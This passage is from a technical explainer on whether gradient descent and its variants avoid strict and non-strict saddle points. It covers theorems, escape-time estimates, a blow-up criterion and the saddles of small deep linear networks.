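2. Near a critical point, g acts approximately like the matrix I − ηH, whose eigenvalues are 1 − ηλᵢ. At a strict saddle at least one λᵢ is negative, so at least one of these eigenvalues exceeds 1.
3. Apply the centre-stable manifold theorem, a classical result about repeated maps. It provides a neighbourhood of the saddle and a smooth surface through it that contains every trajectory that never leaves the neighbourhood. The surface is tangent to the directions that g does not expand, so it has at most n − 1 dimensions and zero volume.
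4. Trace the surface backwards. A trajectory that converges to the saddle must be on the surface after some finite number of steps. If the derivative of g is invertible everywhere, the points that g sends into a set of zero volume also have zero volume, and this remains true over any number of steps.
5. Combine the saddles. Countably many of these neighbourhoods cover all the strict saddles, even when the saddles form continuous families, and a countable union of sets of zero volume has zero volume.

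The theorem assumes that

- the loss has continuous second derivatives;
- the eigenvalues of its Hessian stay between −ℓ and ℓ everywhere, for some constant ℓ;
- the step size is constant and below 1/ℓ, which makes the derivative of g invertible;
- the start comes from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.

This result rules out strict saddles as limits but doesn't show that gradient descent converges. For losses with a convergent Taylor series around every point, known results show that it converges if the trajectory stays bounded. If the loss also has the strict saddle property, the limit is a local minimum with probability one.

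### Dropping the assumptions

Neural networks easily break the second assumption. The squared loss of a two-layer linear network is a degree-four polynomial in the weights, so its Hessian grows without bound. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended the result to some functions of this kind and to non-isolated saddles. The latter matters because a network's symmetries often turn a single saddle into a connected family.

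In practice, the step size also changes during training. A backtracking line search, for instance, tries a large step and shrinks it until the loss falls by enough. A small change in the current point can make the chosen step jump, so the map g is no longer continuous and the classical theorem does not apply. In *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, Musat and Boumal (2026) start the search from the last accepted step, rather than the large initial one, when the gradient is small. If the method converges, its step size must eventually stop changing, and the centre-stable manifold theorem then covers the rest of the run. Only countably many step sizes are possible before that point, so tracing back the points that converge to a strict saddle still gives a set of starting points with zero volume. The proof needs no bound on the Hessian and works for almost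 every initial step size.

When the step size η shrinks to zero on a fixed schedule, the expansion factor 1 + ηλ approaches 1, but the classical theorems assume that it stays above 1 by a fixed margin. In *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization*, Muşat and Boumal (2026) instead require the step sizes to sum to infinity, which makes the total expansion infinite even though the individual factors tend to 1. Their theorem covers schedules such as η₀/(k + 1)^γ, with 0 < γ ≤ 1, for almost every η₀. An earlier theorem for shrinking steps, by Panageas and colleagues in 2019, required isolated saddles.

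The proof also needs all the maps to expand and contract along the same directions at the saddle. Muşat and Boumal show why with two linear maps of the plane, each of which stretches lengths in some direction. Applied in a suitable order, the maps send every point of the plane to the origin in six steps. Gradient descent cannot do this at a strict saddle, because the Hessian's eigenvectors there do not depend on the step size.

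Randomised coordinate descent changes one randomly chosen weight at a time, so its direction varies from step to step. This randomness doesn't push it off a saddle, because every partial derivative is zero there. *Randomized Coordinate Gradient Descent Almost Surely Escapes Strict Saddle Points* (Chen, Li and Li, 2025) nevertheless uses a version of the centre-stable manifold theorem for random maps to prove that the set of pairs of starting point and coordinate sequence that lead to a strict saddle has measure zero. The proof assumes that the Hessian is bounded and has no zero eigenvalue at any strict saddle. This excludes the connected families just mentioned, because the curvature along such a family is zero.

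A random start does not always ensure that a method avoids strict saddles. Schedule-free gradient descent, a variant designed to work without a step-size schedule, tracks two vectors of n weights each. One of its updates can map the 2n-dimensional space of pairs onto an n-dimensional set, which could lie entirely within the zero-volume set of pairs that lead to strict saddles. The theorem in *Understanding Schedule-Free Methods in Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) therefore assumes one random perturbation during the run, after which the pair again has a probability density and the method avoids strict saddles with probability one.

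### Why "almost surely" gives no time limit

All these theorems describe what happens after infinitely many steps. The bad set has zero volume, but the region within a small distance of it has positive volume, and escape from there can take arbitrarily long. The guarantee can therefore mean little in practice. For example, under the shrinking schedule η₀/(k + 1) with η₀ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the expansion factors multiply to only about t^0.1 after t steps. Gradient descent on the quadratic still avoids the saddle, but from an initial offset of 0.01 it needs more than 10¹⁹ steps to reach y = 1.

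With a constant step size, long waits at a single saddle are rare unless the curvature is weak. If y starts uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance that escape takes more than t steps is (1 + ηλ)^(−t). For η = 0.1 and λ = 1, about one start in 14,000 needs more than 100 steps. A random start right beside the saddle therefore usually escapes quickly, but the surface further away can steer nearly all runs towards the bad set before they reach the saddle.

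Simon Du and colleagues give a simple example of such steering in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*. A long slope, on which the function curves upward in y, leads to the saddle of x² − y². With a step size of ¼, each step on the slope moves x forward by one unit and halves y, so after R steps y has shrunk by a factor of 2^R. Near the saddle, y grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, so it takes about 1.7R steps to return to its original size.

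### A chain of strict saddles

Du and colleagues' main construction repeats this effect at one saddle after another. Near the first saddle, the function is −γx₁² + Cx₂², with C > γ > 0. Gradient descent leaves along x₁, which grows by a factor of 1 + 2ηγ per step, while x₂ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ηC. After T₁ steps, it leaves the first saddle and arrives near a second, where the function curves upward in x₁ and downward in x₂. It can now escape only along x₂, which has been shrinking for T₁ steps.

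To recover, x₂ must grow by at least the factor it lost. Growth is slower than the shrinkage was, because γ is smaller than C, so the recovery takes at least (C/γ)T₁ steps. The total time T₂ until gradient descent leaves the second saddle therefore satisfies

T₂ ≥ ((C + γ)/γ) T₁

With n variables, the construction places n saddles along the path. Gradient descent leaves the i-th saddle along the i-th variable, which has been shrinking at every earlier saddle, so the total elapsed time grows by a factor of at least (C + γ)/γ at each saddle. The proof sets γ = 1 and C = e ≈ 2.72, so the factor is about 3.7. Reaching the minimum therefore takes at least about 136,000 steps with ten variables and 9 × 10²⁷ with fifty.

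Each of these saddles is clearly strict, with an eigenvalue of −2, and gradient descent would escape any one of them alone in a few dozen steps from a typical start. With all of them present, gradient descent with any step size up to 1/ℓ takes exponentially many steps with probability one when the start is drawn uniformly from the cube with coordinates between −1 and 1. Du and colleagues make the function smooth by joining its quadratic pieces with polynomials, then reflect it so that the saddles do not lie on a boundary and extend it to the whole space. The bounds on the function's size, slope and curvature grow only polynomially with n.

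They also ran gradient descent on the function with five and ten variables. The loss stayed flat at each saddle in turn, and each flat stretch was longer than the last by a roughly constant factor that rose with C/γ, consistent with the analysis.

Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, constructs a function of two variables on which gradient descent can also need exponentially many steps, so the slowdown does not require many dimensions. Such examples rule out a general polynomial time bound for plain gradient descent, even when every saddle is strict, but they do not show that training losses behave this way. In Du and colleagues' construction, the direction that leads out of each saddle curves upward at every earlier saddle, and the minima lie outside the region where training starts. Du and colleagues leave open whether the result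 holds when a minimum lies inside that region. For some structured problems, such as computing the square root of a matrix, researchers have proved that gradient descent from a reasonable random start stays away from the saddles.

### Adding noise at the right moments

A little noise removes the exponential delay. Jin and colleagues analyse perturbed gradient descent, which takes ordinary gradient steps until the gradient is shorter than a threshold, then moves to a random point in a small ball around the current one and resumes ordinary steps. It cannot add noise again for a fixed number of steps, t_w. If the loss has not fallen by a set amount, f_w, in that time, the method stops and returns the point it had reached before the noise.

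Adding noise keeps the waits from compounding along the chain of saddles. However earlier saddles changed the exit variable, the noise restores its offset to roughly the radius of the ball the noise is drawn from, up to a factor of √n. Each escape then takes about the same number of steps, so the total grows polynomially with the number of variables. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the flat stretches stayed about equally long when they added noise.

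The proof has to show that the random point in the ball is unlikely to be stuck, meaning that t_w steps from it fail to lower the loss by f_w. On an exact quadratic, the stuck points form a flat slab around the set of points with no offset in the escape direction. On a real loss, the Hessian changes from place to place and bends the slab into a shape that Jin and colleagues compare to a thin pancake. They bound its volume without working out its exact shape.

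The proof compares two starting points in the ball that differ only along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. Each step of gradient descent widens the gap between the two runs, so they cannot both stay near the saddle. For a ball of radius r and a chosen failure probability p, at least one run escapes if the initial gap is pr/(2√n) or more. On any line parallel to the eigenvector, the stuck points, from which gradient descent stays near the saddle, therefore fit into an interval of length pr/√n. The factor √n is needed because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies within about r/√n of the middle slice perpendicular to the eigenvector. With this factor, the stuck points make up less than a fraction p of the ball.

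The waiting time and the required fall in the loss are, up to constants,

t_w ≈ χ / (η√(ρε)) and f_w ≈ √(ε³/ρ) / χ³

where χ is a logarithm that grows with n and with 1/p. The formula for t_w is the escape time of the quadratic again. The curvature λ has become √(ρε), the weakest negative curvature that the method has to detect, and χ replaces ln(1/δ).

Dividing f_w by t_w gives the average fall per step. With η proportional to 1/ℓ, it is about ε²/(ℓχ⁴). Steps taken where the gradient is above the threshold lower the loss at least as fast, up to constants. If the loss can fall by at most Δ in total, the method therefore finishes after at most about

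(ℓΔ/ε²) χ⁴

steps, with probability at least 1 − p. The factor ℓΔ/ε² is the usual bound for reaching a small gradient, so the extra cost of escaping strict saddles is χ⁴. Jin and colleagues describe this as almost free. For a million weights the fourth power of ln n alone is about 36,000, so the description suits the growth rate better than the actual bound. It is still a great improvement on the earlier analysis of noisy gradient descent by Ge and colleagues, whose bound grew at least as fast as n⁴, or 10²⁴ for a million weights.

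### Stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent is already noisy because it chooses training examples at random. Robin Pemantle proved in 1990 that such methods avoid saddles with probability one if the Hessian there has negative eigenvalues and no zero ones. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues, 2020) extends this to connected families of strict saddles, where zero eigenvalues are unavoidable. The negative eigenvalues and any positive ones must stay bounded away from zero along each family. The result holds from any starting point, even one exactly on a saddle.

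The step size at iteration k shrinks like 1/k^a, with a above 0 and at most 1. With a constant step size and persistent noise, the method would not converge to any point, including a saddle. The noise must be bounded and push in every direction, meaning that for each direction u, the average of the positive part of its component along u must be at least some fixed positive constant. Near a strict saddle, such noise keeps creating an offset along the escape direction, and the negative curvature amplifies it.

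Large networks violate the condition on the noise. *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness* points out that with N training examples, the noise lies in a space of at most N − 1 dimensions. The ImageNet dataset has about a million training images, while standard vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, have more than ten million weights. So at any point, the noise has no component in some directions. The noise is also zero wherever every example's gradient is zero.

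The 2026 paper proves avoidance without that condition by again using random starting points. It fixes the sequence of random samples in advance, which makes the method deterministic, with a different map at every step. These maps may move the saddle, and they may expand in different directions. Muşat and Boumal's two linear maps also expanded in different directions, and they sent the whole plane to the origin. The proof uses a change of coordinates to absorb the accumulated differences between the Hessians of the samples and that of the full loss. In the new coordinates, for almost every sequence of samples, the starting points that lead to the saddle lie on a graph of zero volume.

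This argument requires step sizes that shrink but have an infinite sum, with further conditions on how quickly they shrink. It also covers random reshuffling, the usual practice of going through the dataset in a new random order on each pass. Earlier proofs did not cover it because the examples in a pass are not independent. Like the other almost-sure results, it gives no bound on how long escape takes.

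### Where the proofs use a negative eigenvalue

Each of these results relies on negative curvature at a specific step:

| Result | What the negative eigenvalue provides |
|---|---|
| Escape time on the quadratic | The growth factor 1 + ηλ is above 1. |
| Lee and colleagues, constant steps | I − ηH has an eigenvalue above 1, so the surface of bad points has fewer than n dimensions. |
| Musat and Boumal, line search | The same, once the step size has stopped changing. |
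| Muşat and Boumal, shrinking steps | Step k expands some direction by at least 1 + cηₖ, with c > 0 fixed, and the product of these factors is infinite. |
| Chen and colleagues, random coordinates | The product of the random update matrices grows exponentially in some direction. |
| Jin and colleagues, added noise | Two starts that differ along the escape direction separate by a factor of about 1 + η√(ρε) per step. |
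| Mertikopoulos and colleagues, noise in every direction | Offsets created by the noise grow exponentially along the escape direction. |
| *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness*, random samples | After the change of coordinates, the leading part I − ηₖH still expands some direction. |

At a non-strict saddle the lowest eigenvalue is zero, so its factor 1 − ηλᵢ is exactly 1. A large step can still make gradient descent unstable there, because a positive eigenvalue above 2/η gives a factor below −1 and the iterates overshoot by more each time. With smaller steps, no direction expands at first order. The surface in the centre-stable manifold theorem then has all n dimensions and can fill a neighbourhood of the saddle, so the theorem no longer rules out any starting points. For x³, gradient descent does converge to the saddle from a whole interval of starting points.

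## Why does gradient descent stall at a non-strict saddle, and can it stop there for good?

Near a non-strict saddle, even the downhill directions are almost flat, so gradient descent can take a very long time to leave. The descent order determines how long it takes. For some non-strict saddles, gradient descent converges to the saddle from a whole region of starting points and never leaves. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the surface all around the saddle, which the Hessian does not determine.

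### How the delay grows with the descent order

Let x be the distance from the saddle along the best escape path, and suppose that the loss there has fallen by x^k/k. (A different constant in place of 1/k only changes the unit of time.) The slope is then x^(k−1), and gradient flow along the path obeys

dx/dt = x^(k−1)

For k = 2 this is exponential growth, and getting from a distance δ to a distance of 1 takes a time ln(1/δ). For k ≥ 3, the quantity 1/x^(k−2) falls at the constant rate k − 2. It starts at 1/δ^(k−2) and has to come down to 1, which takes

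T = (δ^(−(k−2)) − 1) / (k − 2)

| Starting distance δ | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9 | 50 | 333 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 5,000 | 333,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 | 500,000 | 333 million |

Gradient descent with step size η needs about T/η steps to escape. With η = 0.1 and a start at 0.01, that is about 50 steps for k = 2, 1,000 for k = 3 and 50,000 for k = 4. Starting ten times closer to the saddle adds 2.3 to the escape time T at a strict saddle (k = 2), but multiplies it by about ten for k = 3 and by about a hundred for k = 4.

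Most of this time passes before x has changed much. At a strict saddle, x doubles every 0.69 time units, whatever its size. For k = 4, the first doubling takes about three quarters of the escape time, and if x starts at 0.01, it reaches 0.1 only at time 4,950 of 5,000. The loss plateau is therefore flatter than at a strict saddle, and the drop at its end is more sudden.

The same equation appears in simple networks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) derives it for a product of r small, equal weights, with r in place of k. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) finds the equation's solution along the fastest paths out of the saddle at zero weights. In both cases, the initialisation scale sets the starting distance δ.

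### Why a stopping rule mistakes the delay for convergence

Many optimisation programs stop when the length of the gradient falls below a tolerance. With k = 4, a start at 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.0001, the initial gradient has length 0.000001, so the program stops at once and reports convergence. Without this stopping rule, the gradient would stay below the tolerance until x reached about 0.046, at time 4,770 of 5,000. At the same starting distance from a strict saddle, the gradient has length 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance.

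Watching the run for longer would hardly help. Over the first 1,000 time units, the gradient grows by 40%, from 1.0 to 1.4 millionths, and the loss falls by about a billionth. A growing gradient distinguishes this run from one settling into a minimum, but the sampling noise in stochastic gradient descent would normally hide a change that small. Checking the curvature would help little more, because the second derivative along the path is only −0.0003 at the start.

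The usual theoretical guarantee has the same weakness, because it bounds the number of steps until the gradient is small, and here the gradient is small from the start. Rawal and DeWeese therefore say that standard convergence statements don't capture the delay.

### A saddle that captures half of all starts

For y² + x³, gradient flow moves each variable separately:

dx/dt = −3x² and dy/dt = −2y

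The second equation makes y shrink exponentially. The first has the solution x(t) = x₀/(1 + 3x₀t). If x₀ is positive, x falls towards zero, and after a long time it is close to 1/(3t) whatever its starting value. If x₀ is negative, x decreases to minus infinity. Every starting point with x₀ ≥ 0 therefore flows into the saddle at the origin, and a random starting point in a disc around the saddle does so with probability one half.

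Such a path does not show whether its limit is a saddle or a minimum. For example, y² + x³ has a saddle at the origin and y² + |x|³ has a minimum there, but the two functions are equal wherever x ≥ 0, so gradient flow started in that region follows the same path on both.

Gradient descent can converge to a non-strict saddle even with finite steps. On x³ with a step size of 1/3, it replaces x by x − x². Each step raises 1/x by slightly more than 1, so x shrinks roughly like 1/t. From 0.5 it reaches 0.069 after 10 steps, 0.0094 after 100 and 0.00099 after 1,000. For a general step size η, every start between 0 and 1/(3η) converges to the saddle, while a start beyond 1/(3η) jumps to the negative side and escapes. Increasing the step size therefore shrinks the interval of starts that converge but does not remove it.

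A line search does not prevent convergence to a non-strict saddle either. Musat and Boumal use x³ to show that their avoidance theorem cannot extend to such saddles. Their line search accepts a step if the loss falls by at least a fraction r of the product of the step size and the squared gradient. On x³, with an initial step size of at most 1/3, it accepts that step size at every iteration from any start between 0 and 1 − r, and the method converges to the saddle at 0.

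The rate 1/t also follows from a bound that Lee and colleagues proved in 2016. Suppose that near a critical point, the gradient is at least a constant times h^a, where h is the height of the loss above its value at that point and a is a number between ½ and 1. If gradient descent converges to the point from above, its distance after t steps is at most a constant times

t^(−(1−a)/(2a−1))

The bound is stated for minima, but the part of the proof that gives the rate uses only the fact that the iterates converge, so the rate also applies to saddles. On the rising side of x³, a is 2/3 and the bound is a constant times 1/t. For x^k with any k ≥ 3, a is (k−1)/k on the rising side and the bound becomes a constant times t^(−1/(k−2)), so gradient descent converges to flatter saddles more slowly.

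### The same Hessian, but no capture

The Hessian of x²y + y² at the origin has eigenvalues 0 and 2, just like that of y² + x³. Gradient flow now obeys

dx/dt = −2xy and dy/dt = −x² − 2y

When x is small, y settles within a few time units near −x²/2, the parabola that leads down from this saddle. Substituting y = −x²/2 into the first equation gives dx/dt = x³, the equation for descent order 4. A trajectory that starts at (0.01, 0) therefore takes about 5,000 time units to leave the saddle.

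A path can converge to the saddle only if it starts on the y-axis. By the two equations, ln|x| − y rises at the rate x² along every path with x ≠ 0. This quantity would have to fall to minus infinity as a path approached the origin, so no such path converges there. The y-axis has zero area, so with probability one a random start does not lead to the saddle.

Lee and colleagues observe that at a degenerate critical point, the number of positive eigenvalues no longer determines the shape of the set of starting points that converge to it. Here that set is a half-plane for one function and a line for the other.

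When the Hessian has a single zero eigenvalue and its other eigenvalues are positive, the loss along one curve determines whether the saddle captures a whole region of starting points. Gradient flow first approaches this curve, which passes through the saddle tangent to the flat direction, and then moves downhill along it. For y² + x³, the curve is the x-axis and the loss along it is x³. For x²y + y², the curve is approximately the parabola y = −x²/2 and the loss along it is approximately −x⁴/4. If the lowest power of x in this loss is odd, the curve slopes down towards the saddle on one side, and a whole region flows in. If the lowest power is even and its coefficient is negative, the curve slopes down away from the saddle on both sides, and the starting points that flow into the saddle have zero volume. The saddle therefore always captures a region if the third derivative along the flat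 direction is not zero.

### Expanding the saddle into a sphere of directions

With two or more flat directions there is no single curve to follow. In their 2026 paper on blow-up, Achour and colleagues instead compare all directions out of the saddle at once. Their method, in outline, is this:

1. Expand the loss around the saddle up to the lowest order k at which some derivative is not zero. The terms of that order make up the leading form P, a polynomial in which every term has degree k.
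2. Write each displacement from the saddle as ru, where r is its length and u is a direction of length one. Let p be the restriction of P to the unit sphere of directions. Close to the saddle, gradient flow is approximately

   dr/dt = −k r^(k−1) p(u) and du/dt = −r^(k−2) ∇p(u)

3. Divide both right-hand sides by r^(k−2). This changes the speed of the flow but not its path, and gives

   dr/ds = −k p(u) r and du/ds = −∇p(u)

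4. Look for the points on the sphere r = 0 where this new flow is at rest. They are the critical points of p.

Mathematicians call this construction a blow-up because it replaces the saddle point with a sphere. On that sphere, the direction u moves downhill on p at a speed that no longer vanishes.

Suppose u\* is a critical point of p. If p(u\*) is negative, r grows exponentially near u\*, and the path leaves the saddle. If p(u\*) is zero or positive, r does not grow to first order, so the path can escape only by turning away from u\*. It turns away exponentially if the Hessian of p has a negative eigenvalue at u\*. If either p(u\*) or an eigenvalue of this Hessian is negative, the rescaled flow has an expanding direction, and the centre-stable manifold theorem applies to it, although the theorem gave no useful limit at the original saddle.

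This leads to two definitions:

- A saddle is **weakly strict** if some derivative of finite order is not zero there, and the Hessian of p has a negative eigenvalue at every critical point of p where p is zero or positive.
- A weakly strict saddle is **tamed** if every critical point of p is isolated, meaning that it has a neighbourhood containing no other.

Achour and colleagues prove that the starting points from which gradient flow converges to a tamed weakly strict saddle have measure zero, even when all such saddles are counted together. If the loss has a convergent Taylor series around every point, they also show that, from almost every starting point, gradient flow cannot come arbitrarily close to a bounded connected family of these saddles without converging to it.

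Tameness helps to show that the direction converges. If the critical points on the sphere are isolated, there are only finitely many, and the proof shows that the direction of a path converging to the saddle must eventually stay near one of them. If they form a continuous family, the direction might keep drifting along it. The paper conjectures that the result holds without tameness for losses with convergent Taylor series.

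Every strict saddle is weakly strict, because k is 2, the critical points of p are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and p can always decrease by turning towards an eigenvector with negative curvature. But not every strict saddle is tamed. For x² + y² − z², every direction with z = 0 is a critical point, and these directions form a circle. The older theorems already cover strict saddles like this one, so whether a saddle is tamed matters only if it is non-strict.

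### The criterion applied to examples

The monkey saddle, x³ − 3xy², passes this test. On the unit circle its leading form is cos 3θ, which has six isolated critical points. The three with positive value, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, are the ridges. Each is a maximum of cos 3θ, with second derivative −9, so a path slightly off a ridge turns away from it. The other three are the valley floors, where the value is negative.

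For this saddle the whole flow can be worked out directly. In polar coordinates it obeys

dr/dt = −3r² cos 3θ and dθ/dt = 3r sin 3θ

and r³ sin 3θ stays constant along every path. This quantity is zero at the saddle, so a path can reach the saddle only if sin 3θ is zero from the start. That leaves the three ridge lines, since the flow along the valley floors runs outwards. All other paths come in beside a ridge, turn and leave through a valley.

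Changing one coefficient is enough to make a saddle of this kind attract a whole region of starting points. The function x³ + 2xy² also has a zero Hessian at the origin, and it again decreases in half of all directions, those with negative x. But on the unit circle it has a local minimum with positive value at (1, 0), so paths near the positive x-axis turn towards that axis as they approach the origin. Every path that starts with |y| < x/√2 flows into the saddle. This wedge contains about a fifth of all directions.

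The rescaled equations show that this happens in general. If p has a local minimum at u\* with positive value, and its Hessian there has only positive eigenvalues, then both r and the deviation from u\* shrink exponentially. Trajectories that start anywhere in some region of positive volume therefore converge to the saddle.

The leading form of both y² + x³ and x²y + y² is y², their only quadratic term. On the unit circle it equals sin²θ, which has minima of zero in the two directions of the x-axis. Both functions therefore fail the criterion, but only for the first does gradient descent converge to the saddle from a whole region of starting points. This shows that the criterion is sufficient for avoiding the saddle but not necessary.

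Every non-strict saddle with any positive curvature fails in this way, because its leading form is quadratic and never negative, so the flat directions are minima of p with value zero. Only non-strict saddles whose Hessian is zero can pass. This is a serious restriction for networks because Jacot and colleagues expect deep linear networks with small initial weights to leave the saddle at zero weights and then visit others, and the Hessian at those later saddles is positive in some directions.

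| Loss | Leading form at the origin | Passes the criterion? | Starts that flow into the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ − 3xy² | x³ − 3xy² | yes | three rays |
| x³ + 2xy² | x³ + 2xy² | no | a wedge about 71 degrees wide |
| y² + x³ | y² | no | a half-plane |
| x²y + y² | y² | no | a line |
| ½(1 − xyz)² | −xyz | yes | four rays |
| ½(1 − abcd)² | −abcd | no | eight rays |

### An error about the saddle at zero weights

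The last two losses in the table belong to the smallest deep linear networks, with three and four scalar weights. Achour and colleagues give the three-weight case as an example of a tamed weakly strict saddle. They also state, as a corollary, that the saddle at zero weights is weakly strict in deep linear networks of any depth, provided that the matrix XYᵀ is not zero. (This matrix sums the products of each input with its target.)

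The corollary is wrong for four or more layers. With four scalar weights, the leading form −abcd and all its first and second derivatives are zero at the direction (1, 0, 0, 0). This direction is therefore a critical point of p with value zero, where the Hessian of p has no negative eigenvalue. The proof of the corollary uses a lemma that requires this Hessian to be non-zero, without checking that it is. The same problem arises in networks of any width with at least four layers, at a direction in which only the first weight matrix is non-zero.

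Even so, training need not converge to such saddles. For the loss ½(1 − abcd)², gradient flow obeys da/dt = (1 − abcd)bcd, and b, c and d obey matching equations. Multiplying each equation by its own weight gives the same right-hand side, so the squares of the weights all change at the same rate and differences such as a² − b² stay constant. At every saddle of this loss, at least two weights are zero, so their squares are equal. Gradient flow therefore cannot converge to a saddle if all four weights start with different absolute values. Almost every starting point meets this condition, so gradient flow almost never converges even to the saddle at the origin, which fails the criterion.

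The proofs are less complete for wider networks. Jacot and colleagues study gradient flow from random Gaussian weights as the initialisation scale goes to zero. They prove that the flow leaves the saddle at zero weights along one of the fastest escape paths, with probability one for networks of up to three layers. For deeper networks they prove this only with a probability of at least one half, because they could not rule out that the flow gets stuck at this saddle or at others connected to it.

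The one half can come from a symmetry. Reversing the sign of one weight matrix reverses the sign of the leading form, so half of all starting points near the saddle have a lower loss than the saddle. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so it cannot reach the saddle from those points. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the escape probability is one at every depth. Removing the tameness assumption from the theorem on weakly strict saddles would not prove this for four or more layers, because the saddle at zero weights is not weakly strict at those depths.

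### Almost every start escapes, but slowly

Gradient flow avoids the monkey saddle from almost every start, but it can take arbitrarily long to leave. Integrating the equation for θ gives a median leaving time of about 0.4/δ for starts at distance δ from the saddle in a random direction. That is 40 time units for δ = 0.01 and 400 for δ = 0.001. Starts near a ridge take longer because the path first moves towards the saddle. About one start in 500 takes more than ten times the median.

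Long stays, though still rare, are also more likely at the monkey saddle than at a strict saddle. The chance of staying longer than a time t falls exponentially with t at a strict saddle, but only like 1/t³ at the monkey saddle when t is large. Doubling t there cuts the chance by a factor of about eight.

Gradient descent stays near the saddle of x²y + y² even longer. It escapes from almost every starting point, but the typical escape time grows like 1/δ², consistent with descent order 4. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* had already shown that gradient descent can be delayed enormously even when it almost surely avoids saddles. Its construction needs many strict saddles in a row, but a single non-strict saddle is enough to cause a long delay if training starts close to it.

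Paths that start further from the monkey saddle rarely pass close to it. A path that starts on the unit circle at an angle φ from a ridge comes no closer to the saddle than (sin 3φ)^(1/3). To get within 0.01, it must start within about 0.0000003 radians of a ridge, as one in three million random directions do. For the strict saddle x² − y², the proportion is one in 31,000. The monkey saddle therefore affects fewer of the paths that start at a distance, although it delays nearby paths for longer. These long delays matter most when training starts beside the saddle, as it does when the initial weights are small, or when the shape of the landscape leads training towards it.

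### What changes with finite steps

The theorem of Achour and colleagues concerns gradient flow, and its proof does not carry over directly to gradient descent. Dividing the equations by r^(k−2) leaves the path of a flow unchanged. But gradient descent takes discrete steps, and a step of size η in the original time has size ηr^(k−2) in the rescaled time. The rescaled steps therefore shrink to zero as the iterates approach the saddle, at a rate that depends on the path.

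The finite-step theorems for strict saddles do not apply to non-strict saddles, because they all rely on a negative eigenvalue of the Hessian, which a non-strict saddle lacks. The conclusion of *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* that saddle points are of little concern in practice therefore applies only to strict saddles.

There is still reason to expect a finite-step version to hold. Suppose gradient descent were converging to a weakly strict saddle along a direction u\* with p(u\*) > 0. Then r^(k−2) would shrink like 1/t, and each step would multiply any deviation from u\* by about 1 + c/t, with c > 0. The product of these factors grows without bound, but only as a power of t. Step sizes that shrink like 1/t produce the same rate of expansion at a strict saddle, and the 2019 theorem by Panageas and colleagues covers that case. But the theorem assumes a schedule fixed in advance,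 whereas the effective step size here depends on the earlier iterates, so this argument is only heuristic.

For the monkey saddle, a direct calculation gives a proof. One step of gradient descent multiplies r³ sin 3θ by

1 − 27η²r² + 54η³r³ cos 3θ

If a run converged to the saddle, r would shrink fast enough for the sum of r² over all steps to be finite. The product of the factors would then stay away from zero, and so would r³ sin 3θ, unless some step landed exactly on a line where sin 3θ is zero. But r³ sin 3θ must approach zero in any run that converges to the saddle, so only runs that land exactly on one of those lines can do so. The set of starting points that lead to those lines has zero area. A similar calculation with ln|x| − y shows that gradient descent with small steps also avoids the saddle of x²y + y² from almost every starting point.

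A general theorem about non-strict saddles would need a theory of parabolic fixed points, where a step is the identity to first order in some direction. *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2025) analyses one in a least-squares problem to prove convergence. The proof constructs a curve leading into the fixed point and shows that gradient descent approaches the curve and then follows it inwards. For a non-strict saddle, the task would be to show that the set of starting points that approach it in this way has zero volume, which is false for some non-strict saddles, such as the one in x³.

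## Which saddles of deep linear networks are non-strict?

Under mild conditions on the training data, a linear network with two weight matrices has only strict saddles. A linear network with three or more also has non-strict saddles. Whether a saddle is strict depends partly on the ranks of products of the weight matrices, where the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output.

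### One weight per layer

The smallest linear networks have one weight in each layer, and a single training example with input 1 and target 1 is enough to show the difference. With two weights, the loss is

½(w₂w₁ − 1)² = ½ − w₁w₂ + ½w₁²w₂²

The gradient vanishes at the origin, and only the term −w₁w₂ contributes to the Hessian there. The Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and −1 off it, so its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The origin is a strict saddle because one eigenvalue is negative, and the loss falls when both weights grow together.

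With three weights, the loss is

½(w₃w₂w₁ − 1)² = ½ − w₁w₂w₃ + ½w₁²w₂²w₃²

This has no quadratic terms, so the Hessian at the origin is the zero matrix. The leading term, −w₁w₂w₃, is negative when all three weights are positive, so the origin is a non-strict saddle of descent order 3.

The three-weight network has other saddles too. The derivative with respect to each weight is (w₁w₂w₃ − 1) times the product of the other two weights, so the gradient vanishes at the minima, where w₁w₂w₃ = 1, and wherever at least two weights are zero. The saddles therefore fill the three coordinate axes. Near (a, 0, 0), the quadratic part of the loss is −aw₂w₃, so the Hessian has eigenvalues a, −a and 0. For a ≠ 0, the saddle is strict and its most negative curvature is −|a|.

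Three lines of strict saddles thus meet at one non-strict saddle, and the negative curvature shrinks to zero as they approach it. Under gradient flow, the growth rate of a tiny offset along the escape direction is a hundred times lower at a = 0.01 than at a = 1. Even without the origin, this loss would fail the strict saddle property with constants, because no positive γ is a lower bound on the magnitude of the negative curvature along an entire line.

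In a longer chain, every saddle again has at least two zero weights. Suppose m weights are zero and the others multiply to P. Close to the saddle, the loss is then approximately ½ minus P times the product of the m small weights, so the descent order is m. For four weights, the saddles are as follows:

| Zero weights | Example | Most negative curvature | Descent order | Where these saddles lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
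| two | (a, b, 0, 0) | −\|ab\| | 2 | six planes, without the axes |
| three | (a, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | the four axes, without the origin |
| four | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 4 | one point |

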